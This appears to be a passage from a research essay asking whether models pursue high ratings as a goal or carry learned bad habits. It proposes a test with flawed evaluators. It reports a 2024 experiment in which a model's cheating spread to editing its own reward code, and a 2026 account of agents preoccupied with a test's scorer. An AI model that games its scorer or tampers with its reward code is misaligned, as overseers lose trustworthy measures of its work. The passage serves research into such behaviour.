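None of these results shows whether a model pursues approval as a goal or has learned a bad habit. A more direct test would train models on ratings with one known flaw, then let them discover a different flaw in a new evaluator. A model that had learned to pursue high ratings should exploit the new flaw, while one that had learned a slightly wrong value should mostly repeat the old mistake. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues that came close to this test, the model's cheating spread to its own reward code, which it had never practised editing. This happened so rarely that the result fits a collection of bad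 habits at least as well as a stable goal of getting reward. Such cheating may not be as rare in more capable systems, since METR's 2026 account described agents that seemed preoccupied with a test's scorer.
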